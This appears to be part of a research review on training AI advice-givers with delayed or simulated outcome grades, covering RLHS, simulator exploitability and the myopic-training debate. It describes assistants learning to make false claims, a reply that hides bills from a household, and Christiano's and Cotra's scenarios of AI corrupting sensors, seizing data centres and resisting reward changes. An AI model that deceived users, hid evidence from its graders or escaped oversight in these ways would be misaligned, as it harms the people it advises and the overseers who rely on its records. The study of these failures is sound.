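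Evidence on outcome bias in AI judges is more indirect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a tendency to overlook bad reasoning when the final result is correct among its biases. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that could inspect a database to check whether an agent had moved its contents properly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When it read a false warning attributed to an expert before checking, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. News of a bad outcome might sway a judge similarly.

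Collecting more outcomes helps with luck but not with a biased grader. If each grade is off by a constant bias $b$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ grades has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} .$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. If successes count as 1 and failures as 0, $\sigma$ is about 0.5, so after 1,560 outcomes luck typically moves the average by about 1.3 percentage points. If graders mark one style of advice five points too high, that style's average will still be five points too high after a million outcomes.

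Outcome bias sometimes averages out over many cases and sometimes doesn't. A grader who praises the physician for every survivor and blames them equally for every death is unfair in each case, but over thousands of patients the average grade follows the survival rate. The average becomes misleading when the grader overreacts to failure. Suppose a successful operation is worth 1, a death is worth −5, and leaving the patient alone is worth 0. With a 92% survival rate, operating is worth $0.92 \times 1 - 0.08 \times 5 = 0.52$ on average. A grader who believes in hindsight that every death was foreseeable and scores each one −20 would give operating an average grade of −0.68. A model trained on those grades would learn to advise against an operation it should recommend. Forecasts of public events largely avoid this problem, because the event itself determines the grade.

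### When the agent is still acting

In the cases above, the model could no longer do anything about its output. A wholesale simulation that Bansal and colleagues published in November 2026 instead gives an agent 90 mornings to notice that its earlier orders have gone wrong and respond. Across 859 runs of 16 models, only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. In some versions of the task, customers who receive incomplete deliveries order less in later weeks. Agents wrote down that connection in 21.4 percent of those runs, and in only 3.7 percent they also protected all their customers from further shortages within three mornings.

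To train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the researchers restarted old runs from a morning between day 60 and day 85. The model played each one four times to the end of the quarter. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it made more money than the original run and 0 otherwise. The researchers had also tried rewarding the profit in dollars, but a crashed run counted as a loss of \$65,000. Compared with that, the other continuations looked good even when they made over \$3,000 less than the original run.

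On a business the model had not seen before, training cut the share of quarters with losses above \$10,000 from three in twelve to one in twelve. Average profit improved by \$1,489, with a standard error of \$1,133, so the gain could still be luck. If the true gain is that size, detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 55 quarters for each version of the model instead of 12.

These results don't show whether late grades improve single answers, because each reward covered 5 to 30 mornings of decisions and training gave every decision in a continuation the same credit. The later grade for the heat-pump reply depends on that one reply, the household's decisions, and chance.

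Bansal and colleagues used the simulator to remove much of that chance. All four continuations started from the same morning and had the same random events afterwards, so differences in profit came from the agent's decisions. Outside a simulator, nobody can run the same winter twice to compare the effects of the frank reply and the rosy one.

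## Showing the grader a simulated outcome

A simulator can run the same winter a thousand times before the household buys anything. A developer who grades advice by its simulated consequences doesn't have to wait a year or track down people who have stopped answering surveys, and nobody has to follow bad advice for the developer to find out that it was bad. However, the grade depends on the quality of the simulation.

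The most developed version of this idea is RLHS, which Liang and colleagues at Princeton University released in 2025 and published in the 2026 *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They make the surprisingly strong claim that simulated hindsight helps even when the simulator is the same model that gives the advice.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

An immediate grade depends on the rater's prediction of what the advice will lead to, and the advice influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore get a higher grade either by being more useful or by making the rater more optimistic, and training reinforces both. Reinforcing the second produces an assistant that invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones, which Liang and colleagues call "positive illusion."

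They separate the two routes by defining two values for a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and $s$ the facts about the world, such as whether a television has the resolution the user needs. $EU(s, z)$ is the expected usefulness of everything that follows if the facts are $s$ and a person in state of mind $z$ acts on the advice. Leaving out the symbols for preferences and time, the foresight value is

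$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big],$$

where $b$ is the user's own belief about the facts. The hindsight value replaces that belief with a world model's estimate, $P^W$:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z)\big].$$

The user's state of mind affects both values because it determines what the user does. In the foresight value, it also determines what outcome the user expects, and advice can inflate the grade through that expectation.

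In an example with invented numbers, a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An assistant falsely claims that the television has 8K. The customer is now 90 percent sure that it does and buys it, so the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If a world model estimates the chance of 8K at 10 percent, the hindsight value is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. An honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing, so its foresight and hindsight values are both 0. The false claim therefore scores 0.8 higher than the honest answer when graded immediately and 0.8 lower when graded in hindsight.

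Immediate grading does seem to produce such claims. In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping assistant they had trained on immediate grades, controlling what it knew about the cheapest product. When the product details didn't mention the feature the customer wanted, the assistant said the product had it in 20.9 percent of cases before training and 84.5 percent after. When the details showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the assistant took to be true. They concluded that training had weakened the link between those estimates and the assistant's claims more than it had damaged the estimates themselves. Giving the assistant more knowledge would therefore not have solved the problem.

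### From a conversation to a training signal

In RLHS, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and then buys one of three products or nothing. The world model generates the outcome, which here is whether the purchase has the feature the customer required. A grader reads the conversation and its outcome, reads another pair from a different shop's assistant, and picks the better service.

Either of two standard algorithms can then train the assistant on many such choices. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) fits a reward model to the choices and reinforces new answers that score well, keeping each update small. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the assistant without a reward model, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Both algorithms work unchanged, because the simulation affects only which answer the grader prefers. The grade uses no real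 consequences, although the simulator may have learned from some. RLHS therefore falls somewhere between an overseer's forecast and the observed outcomes that Farquhar and colleagues want to keep out of the reward.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the grader learns only about the product the customer bought, as a real customer would. With oracle hindsight, the grader learns about all three products.

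In the main experiments, one model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the world model and the grader, so no person graded anything during training. To test the model as a substitute for people, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. But ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a grader that agreed with the majority three times in four would have a 6 percent chance of matching it in all ten.

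### What the experiments found

The researchers tested RLHS on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the assistant could see the prices and eight features of three options, while the user saw at most the prices. They collected 10,000 training comparisons per setting and trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

They measured success by what they call true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the cheapest television with 8K cost \$1,438, so buying it scored 1, while buying a suitable one for \$1,860 would have scored 0.77.

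For the Llama-2-7B shopping assistant, the results were as follows, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate grades | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate grades | 0.95 | −0.51 |
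| DPO, partial hindsight simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate grades produced an assistant with nearly perfect ratings, but its customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. The average score was −0.71, and because only unsuitable purchases score below zero, at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they had asked for. Training on hindsight grades raised the average to 0.18, which is still far from the maximum. Training achieved 93 percent of that improvement even when the assistant's own, less accurate model simulated the outcomes.

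PPO also did more damage than DPO when trained on immediate grades. A likely reason is that PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforcing whatever scores well, while DPO learns from a fixed set, so PPO has more chances to find answers that inflate the grade.

Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern. Training on immediate grades raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while training with hindsight raised utility substantially. Some of the effect carried over to tasks outside the training. On a question-answering test of how well models recognise fabricated answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57 percent before this training, 50 percent after training on immediate grades for shopping advice, and 58 percent after training with hindsight. On another benchmark, hindsight training reduced sycophancy only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

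The strongest evidence comes from the shopping study, in which 200 participants rated the service before and after learning how their purchase had turned out. Half used an assistant trained on immediate grades, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Each participant was assigned a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the assistant questions. The researchers had generated its answers in advance. At the end, participants could keep the product or return it.

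| | Trained on immediate grades | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Hindsight training barely lowered the initial ratings, and the later ratings no longer fell sharply. The assistant had therefore learned something from the simulated graders that real people valued. But the study covered only ten scenarios, each with a single decision and a feature that anyone could check, and a session took about five minutes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

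### Why a simulated outcome can help

A simulation provides no new observations of the world. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that write machine-learning programs and must choose which one to keep. Running a program can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to predict how each would perform. The researchers prove that a selector that first predicts the outcome can never beat the best selector that decides directly from the same inputs. More computation doesn't change this, because every prediction is calculated from information the selector already had.

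In the shop, though, the simulated outcome gave the grader information it otherwise lacked about whether a product had a feature that the customer couldn't see. A grader with access to the product details could have caught many of the false claims without any simulation. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that graders should have access to facts that the assistant can misrepresent, and weaker evidence that a model can usefully predict outcomes that are still uncertain. For example, no product listing contains the household's heating bills for next winter, so a simulator would have to estimate them from general information about draughty houses.

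Simulation could still help a grader who has all the relevant facts. The theorem uses the best possible selector for comparison, but an overly optimistic reply may mislead a real grader. Predicting the consequences separately, without reading the reply's claims about them, could correct for that.

A grader with partial hindsight can also miss information that an assistant withheld. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One at \$950 and another at \$770 both qualify, but the hindsight-trained assistant says that only the \$950 model does. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain. The researchers score the purchase 0.81 because the customer overpaid by \$180. A grader with oracle hindsight would have seen the cheaper model.

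### How far ahead to simulate

Any simulation has to stop somewhere, which leaves out later consequences. Liang and colleagues calculate how much this can matter. Suppose that the reward at each step lies within a range of width $R$, and that the simulation stops after $N$ steps. The estimated difference in usefulness between two ways of advising is then wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}.$$

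This is the most that the missing steps could add up to. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, so $R = 2$, the bound is about 6.3 at $N = 10$ and 0.09 at $N = 50$, compared with a largest possible difference of 20 over an unlimited future. If each step is a week, simulating about a year captures nearly all of the discounted reward.

The researchers apply the bound to a grader's choices, assuming the grader picks the better outcome more reliably when the difference is larger. Suppose this grader would prefer the better of two answers 73 percent of the time after seeing their entire futures. If the grader sees only 50 steps of each future, the figure must lie between 71 and 75 percent. With ten steps, the bound allows anything from below 1 percent to above 99 percent, because the missing steps might reverse the comparison.

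The proof shows that leaving out late consequences makes little difference if the simulation is long enough. It assumes the earlier steps, so it doesn't establish that the outcome shown to the grader is true or that the assistant had no influence over it.

Errors in those earlier steps accumulate. Lee and colleagues prove a bound in which the error from simulating a program's run grows with the number of stages. A similar worst-case calculation works for advice. Suppose that the simulator's probabilities for the next step are off by at most one percentage point, so that after $t$ steps they may be off by up to $t$ points. With the same discount and range as before, the possible errors in comparing two answers are:

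| Steps simulated | From stopping early | From the simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Lengthening the simulation from 10 steps to 50 is worthwhile, but after that nearly all the possible error comes from the simulator, which more steps can't remove. These are worst cases. Typical errors may be much smaller, but training doesn't produce typical cases because it selects for whatever earns a high grade.

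### Steering users towards the simulator's mistakes

Liang and colleagues argue that if the developer keeps the conversation out of a world model's prompt, the model's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant "has no incentive to distort them". They are right that the assistant can't directly make the model's forecasts more favorable. But the assistant's advice still affects what the user chooses, and therefore which of the model's mistakes affect the grade.

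The following example is analysis, not an experimental result. A user has two options:

| Option | True value | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Advice that leads the user to the first option earns 0.5, and advice that leads to the second earns 0.8. Training therefore reinforces recommending the second, which leaves the user 0.2 worse off. The assistant has not altered the simulator, and it may not have said anything false.

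More generally, suppose that advice $y$ leads the user to choose option $a$ with probability $p(a \mid y)$. Let $V(a)$ be the option's true value and $e(a)$ the simulator's error. The expected grade is

$$\sum_a p(a \mid y)\,\big[V(a) + e(a)\big].$$

RLHS makes $e(a)$ independent of the advice, but $p(a \mid y)$ still depends on it. Training therefore favours advice that steers users towards options with large positive errors. Random errors average out over many simulations, and an error of the same size on every option cancels. If the simulator overrated both options by 0.3, their values would be 0.8 and 0.6, still in the right order. The harmful errors are systematic ones that favour some options over others. If a simulator assumed every house was well insulated, it would overrate heat pumps in draughty houses, and training would again favour the rosy reply.

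Lee and colleagues show how ordinary training can create such errors. In their constructed case, one option succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 30 percent. The record of each attempt contains one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries, which are positive 10 percent of the time for the first option and 90 percent for the second. A crude predictor that fits a single rate per option to the whole record gives 0.16 for the first and 0.85 for the second, so it always picks the worse option. A much richer world model could have a milder form of the same fault if its training mostly rewarded a plausible account of the household's year and only a few sentences of that account concerned the bills.

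*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite of their real order. The paper proves that almost any imperfect simulator is exploitable when the available policies can vary continuously, even if all of them are close to optimal. The theorem concerns an agent that acts directly in the simulated world. In RLHS the user acts, but the same ranking reversals could occur if the assistant has enough influence over the user.

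A reversal might be too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a safe horizon. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the simulator's next-step probabilities, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no two policies can have their order reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the simulator and reality, as long as $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no greater than

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

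With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of one percentage point, the formula rules out reversals larger than about 0.83 out of a best possible total of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same error, it rules out only reversals larger than about 50 out of a best possible total of 100. So the same simulator could be adequate for advice with short-lived effects but unreliable for advice with lasting ones. At a discount factor of zero, simulator errors can't reverse any ranking, because later states don't count.

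The grader is another weak point. The hindsight value is a calculated expectation, but the grader chooses the more satisfactory service after reading both the conversation and the outcome. An assistant may therefore still be rated higher for being charming.

### When simulated users differ from real ones

The outcome also depends on what the simulated user does, and language models imitate people imperfectly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of real customers' messages. UserLM-8b, another simulator, gave nearly twice as many names, order numbers and similar details per message as real customers did. Such a user could make an agent look more competent than it is, because the agent rarely has to deal with missing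 information. Similarly, a simulated household might cope better than a real one with vague advice about its heating.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters for training. The researchers trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They then had 283 people compare the assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained original in 50.6 percent of comparisons, no better than chance, although its reward had risen in training. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent.

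A larger role-playing model didn't help, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate over the original from 68 to 75 percent on a benchmark built from real requests. This suggests that role-playing models lack information about how people behave, and that size alone doesn't supply it.

These judges graded each conversation when it ended, so the experiment tested simulated users, not simulated consequences. It is still relevant to RLHS because the simulated customers there were also role-playing models. RLHS may have succeeded with real people because its simulated customers only had to ask about a feature and choose among four options. Suh and colleagues found the largest differences between their assistants in open-ended work such as creative writing, and no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where an answer is usually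 right or wrong. Advice about a career or a marriage is closer to open-ended work.

An assistant can also learn to exploit the simulated user's habits. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent whose reward rose as it trained with one simulated user, but which performed worse when a different model played the user. This happened when the first simulator's replies varied little, and making them more random produced an agent that coped better with the change. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) identifies sycophancy as one such habit, since a simulated user who agrees with the assistant's mistakes also approves of them. It proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users.

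Some evidence points against exploitation. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a model that writes strategies, which a simulator converts into actions and scores. The researchers showed the model 441 pairs of its own plans, one successful and one not, and asked which would score higher. The model could not reliably tell, which the researchers take as evidence that it had not simply learned what the simulator rewards. This is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the model can explain or predict the score.

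User simulators are improving. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains one on human conversations and on 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents that practised with it outperformed agents that practised with GPT-5.5, whichever of nine unfamiliar models played the user in the test. The method also uses a form of hindsight, drawing on the simulated user's thoughts and later messages to coach the agent on what the user had needed. Because all nine test users were models, the test results are weaker evidence than the comparison with 283 people.

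However accurate a simulator is, its designers still have to choose which outcome it predicts. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a simulator on users' histories, freezes it, and uses its predictions to reward a recommendation system. The simulator can score different recommendations to the same user at the same moment, so luck affects the comparison much less. But it predicts engagement, which flattery can also raise.

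### Using real outcomes to check the simulator

Like any other stand-in, a simulator needs checking against real outcomes, which are expensive to measure. *Position* rates comparing whole conversations by their eventual results as the most expensive method, followed by using models to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it. The cheapest method is to look for signs within a single reply, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective.

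A developer could use a limited supply of real outcomes to train a grader directly, without simulating any. Lee and colleagues did this with 5,000 pairs of programs that researchers had already run. On new pairs, their model picked the better program 79.4 percent of the time, while general-purpose language models were right 53 to 62 percent of the time. When their model had seen neither program in training, its accuracy was 71.5 percent. Equivalent data about advice would be noisier and slower to collect, because a household follows only one piece of advice, whereas anyone can run both programs in a pair.

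Auditing a simulator takes far fewer real outcomes than training on real outcomes does. Suppose the values in the two-option example are success rates, so the simulator predicts 80 percent for an option that really succeeds 30 percent of the time. Thirty real outcomes would estimate the true rate with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is easily small enough to reveal a 50-point error. If training has steered users towards that option, most of the real outcomes will come from it.

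## Does a later grade reward influence over the future?

Real outcomes can show a developer where a simulator goes wrong. But an assistant's advice can change real outcomes, including the ones that later determine its grade. Critics of hindsight evaluation therefore argue that it trains AI systems to influence the future. Their argument has three premises:

1. The grade depends on events after the output.
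2. The output can change those events, including by routes that the designer doesn't want.
3. Training reinforces whatever raises the grade, by any route.

It follows that training rewards influence over the future.

Hindsight grades depend on later events by definition, but only some outputs can change those events. A forecast of next month's rainfall has no effect on the weather. A forecast of a bank run might help to start one, and advice is meant to change what people do.

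A training algorithm can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries, which qualifies the claim about training. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who argued against myopic training in 2020, doubts that an agent would stumble on a way to rewrite its own training code, since even basic precautions would make that hard. Manipulating people is easier to learn, because a little manipulation earns a slightly higher grade and training can then strengthen it gradually. For example, a model might start by telling a household, reasonably, that heating bills vary during the first winter, and later suggest that the household needn't look at them.

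### A third reply about the heat pump

Suppose the chatbot takes that step. Its soothing reply gives mediocre advice, recommending the heat pump and a little draught-proofing. It adds that comparing bills in the first year only causes worry, and that with a fixed monthly payment the household needn't open them. The household is fairly warm and doesn't notice how much electricity it uses. After a year it gives the advice a high grade. In the fourteenth month, the supplier asks for the money the household still owes.

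| Reply | Grade at once | True value | Grade after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rosy | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Soothing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The delayed grade corrected the rosy reply, but it now favours the soothing one over the frank one. Write $V(y)$ for the true value of reply $y$ and $M(y)$ for the amount by which the recorded grade exceeds it. As before, training compares each grade with the average, so the push towards a reply is

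$$\big[V(y) - \bar V\big] + \big[M(y) - \bar M\big],$$

where the bars mark averages over the three replies. For the soothing reply this comes to 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43, so over 90 percent of the push comes from hiding the bills. The frank reply gets 0.43 − 0.20 = 0.23. The algorithm receives only the total and can't tell the two parts apart.

Delayed grading is still better for this household than immediate grading, which would favour the rosy reply and leave the household worse off by 0.5. But the developer can't tell from its records that the frank reply was the best of the three. A recorded grade of 0.7 also doesn't guarantee any minimum true value, since a much more harmful reply could earn the same grade if it hid the harm equally well.

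### Four kinds of influence

A frank reply and a soothing one both count as "influence over the future." The phrase can refer to at least four things, not all of which can be attempted in a single finished answer.

| Influence | Heat-pump example | Can one finished answer attempt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the good result that the user asked for | Getting the house insulated first | Yes |
| Changing what people record or notice | Discouraging the household from checking its bills | Yes |
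| Setting things up for later steps | Telling the household to bring any high bill to the chatbot | Only if a model acts later |
| Keeping a position from which to protect the grade | Keeping control of the account that receives the bills | No, it takes an agent that goes on acting |

Developers want an AI's advice to cause good results, so a grade that gave no credit for them would be useless. Any chatbot can try to change what people notice, because that takes only words. An agent with access to files could also delete an error log or edit the records.

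Setting things up increases reward only if a model takes the later steps. In the programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the easy tests helped the model because it went on to write the program that had to pass them. A chatbot that answers once has no later step of its own, but another copy of it may talk to the same household. Suppose the household returns in March with an alarming bill, and that copy explains it away. The original reply is graded after March, so its invitation to come back with any high bill has helped to raise its grade. A long grading horizon can therefore connect the two conversations, even though the training algorithm treats them as separate episodes.

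To protect a grade, an AI needs continued access to whatever could change it. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, follows an imagined model called Alex, whose developers penalise bad behaviour retroactively when they discover it. Cotra argues that such penalties give Alex an incentive to avoid anything that people could punish later and, once it is powerful enough, a stronger incentive to stop people from changing its rewards at all. The scenario assumes that the company is racing ahead with only simple precautions. A single answer about heating could at most persuade the household to give an agent access to its accounts, and the agent would then have to use that access to protect the grade.

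### Tracing paths to the reward

Causal influence diagrams make part of this argument exact. They show a system's decision, the variables it may affect and its reward (called the utility), with arrows for direct causal effects. A system has a control incentive over a variable if its decision can raise its reward by changing that variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that, in a diagram with one decision, a control incentive over a variable $X$ is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on to the utility. In one of the paper's examples, a control incentive is possible over students' test results and class attendance, but not over illness.

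The test rules incentives out more reliably than it establishes them. If no path runs through a variable, the system has nothing to gain by changing it. If a path does run through it, *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves only that at least one model that fits the diagram has an incentive. In the model constructed for the proof, each variable along the path copies the one before it, so a decision of 1 gives a utility of 1. If $X$ had kept the value it takes when the decision is 0, the utility would have been 0, so the decision earns its reward by changing $X$. In other models with the same arrows, the effect may be too weak to matter. For example, if the household grades in whole stars, a slightly different thermostat setting might never change the grade.

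With an immediate grade from the household, the path is short:

$$\text{reply} \to \text{expectations} \to \text{grade}.$$

The reply still affects the coming winter, but no arrow leads from the winter back to the grade. The chatbot can therefore gain from raising false hopes but not from changing the bills. Waiting a year adds two more paths:

$$\text{reply} \to \text{decisions} \to \text{bills} \to \text{what the household notices} \to \text{grade}$$

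$$\text{reply} \to \text{what the household notices} \to \text{grade}$$

Good advice raises the grade by the longer path and the soothing reply by the shorter one. Path-specific objectives are meant to let a developer keep the longer path and block the shorter one.

In simulated hindsight, the actual bills drop out, because the grade is final before any real winter begins. The simulated household takes the place of the real one:

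| Does a path to the grade run through... | Immediate | Observed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's expectations? | Yes | Yes | Yes, the simulated reader's |
| The household's decisions? | No | Yes | Yes, the simulated household's |
| The real bills? | No | Yes | No |
| What the household notices about its bills? | No | Yes | Only if the grader relies on what the simulated household notices |

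In the last row, the result depends on what the designer lets the grader see. The soothing reply works in the simulation too if the grader sees only what the simulated household noticed, but it fails if the grader sees the bills themselves. If a developer later retrains the simulator on records of real households, there is also a slower route of influence, because replies in one round of training can affect grades in the next, though not their own.

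The test does not determine how strong an incentive is or whether the designer would want it. It also covers only one decision, so analyzing an agent that makes many decisions requires a more complicated diagram.

### Whether an overseer's forecast is any safer

Supporters of myopic training would ask an overseer to predict the bills, so that the grade no longer depends on the real ones. Ngo argues this makes little difference to the incentives. Let $R$ be an ordinary reward, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible. An overseer with perfect foresight could use $Q^*$ as an immediate grade. A myopic agent trained on that grade would learn the same behaviour as an ordinary agent trained on $R$. If $R$ made it worthwhile to seize resources, both agents would learn to seize them.

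The conversion also works in reverse. Given any immediate approval function $M$, define the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. An ordinary agent trained on this reward has the same best behaviour as a myopic agent trained on $M$. For the hypothetical coding agent, asking the user a question led to rewards of 0, 2 and 10, worth 9.9 in total with $\gamma = 0.9$. An overseer who graded the question at 9.9 could therefore teach even a myopic agent to ask it. At the next step, the remaining rewards are worth $2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$. The formula gives $9.9 - 0.9 \times 11 = 0$, which was the question's original reward.

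Ngo grants that this equivalence fails if the agent can influence the training process, and manipulating the overseer is one way to do that. But in Ngo's view, a forecasting overseer can be manipulated too. Suppose an AI system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer grades each paragraph by predicting how the book will turn out. The system plans a bestseller full of propaganda for AI. To grade the opening, the overseer has to predict what the later chapters will contain, and the predicted propaganda may be as persuasive as the real thing. A vaguer prediction would be safer but less useful. For example, an overseer supervising the building of a rocket has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

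Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, defended myopic training by asking who has to work out which actions will have good long-term effects. With ordinary rewards, the agent does this, and a small mistake in the reward can make a disastrous plan score well. With approval, the overseer does it, perhaps with help from AI systems, and Shah thinks small mistakes are then much less likely to encourage disasters. For instance, a boat-racing agent once learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race, which a person approving each move would have rejected.

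Ngo replied that a person watching that closely could also have penalised the circles under ordinary rewards. The two agreed that they differed over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah expected that they could if the overseer, with AI assistance, remained more capable than the agent. Shah conceded that if the agent were more capable than its overseer, the grade would probably have to depend on how good the consequences were.

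In their exchange, Shah had suggested that an overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions before grading each one. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and objected that it brings manipulation back. If an agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer into thinking the result is wonderful, the overseer will approve of all ten, much as ordinary training would have credited them all. Shah agreed that anyone worried about ten-step manipulation shouldn't wait ten steps before grading.

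The heat-pump example gives Shah's position some support. The soothing reply openly discourages the household from looking at its bills, and a careful overseer could mark it down before anything happened. After a year, the household has nothing to complain about. But a hindsight grader can read the reply too, and later evidence sometimes exposes manipulation that the text alone would not. Ngo gives the example of an agent whose plan changes sharply when the overseer starts paying attention, which suggests that the original plan was manipulative. The equivalence proof concerns graders with perfect forecasts, so it doesn't settle Ngo and Shah's disagreement about the mistakes that real graders make.

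### Outcomes that look good in hindsight

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote a story in 2021 about what might happen if people graded increasingly capable AI systems by results. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and defence. People no longer understand their plans, so they judge the systems by whether products sell, accounts grow and cities stay safe. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with new investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a good quarter. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the city's communications still look normal.

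People fix each of these problems by looking later and in more places. If a client eventually discovers a fraud, the adviser receives a large penalty. People replace the original figures with corrected audits and use satellites to monitor the city. These fixes work for years. The systems learn to treat early signs of success only as clues to what people will conclude later. But machines also come to build and maintain the sensors, and eventually nobody can check them independently. In the end, machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with good news, by which time people are dead or have lost all power.

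Christiano explained that each machine in the story searches for plans whose outcome people will judge good in hindsight. The machines work together successfully, since each gets what it was aiming at. Christiano made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, so the story is not a forecast. It also assumes that the systems aim for good later judgements, which is a claim about their goals as well as their training. Still, it shows how hindsight could repair one failure after another while always depending on records that the systems might learn to control. A chatbot whose only output is one answer about heating has no control over the records used to judge it.

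Penalties for discovered deception leave a similar gap. Suppose a developer finds out about the soothing reply's trick in a fraction $d$ of households and changes those grades to −1. The reply's average grade becomes

$$0.7(1-d) - d = 0.7 - 1.7d,$$

which falls below the frank reply's 0.5 once $d$ exceeds about 12 percent. At a detection rate of 20 percent, the average is 0.36 and the frank reply wins comfortably. But a subtler version of the trick, which the developer detects only 5 percent of the time, would average about 0.62 and win again. The penalty works against whatever the developer can detect and leaves an advantage for whatever it can't.

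### How long the grade stays open

Byrnes (2025), in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, makes the same point about any reward that depends only on what a system visibly does and on the state of the world. With such a reward, a penalty for lying is hard to distinguish from a penalty for getting caught lying. Byrnes expects very capable systems trained this way to scheme, that is, to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

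Shah replies to Byrnes that any reward covers only a limited period of past action, which Shah calls $T$. Shah expects training to encourage sneaky attempts to gain power only if they pay off within $T$, and $T$ is currently short. This holds for ordinary training on outcomes as well as for myopic training. Shah still favours myopic training, but thinks Byrnes has shown that scheming might happen, not that it will.

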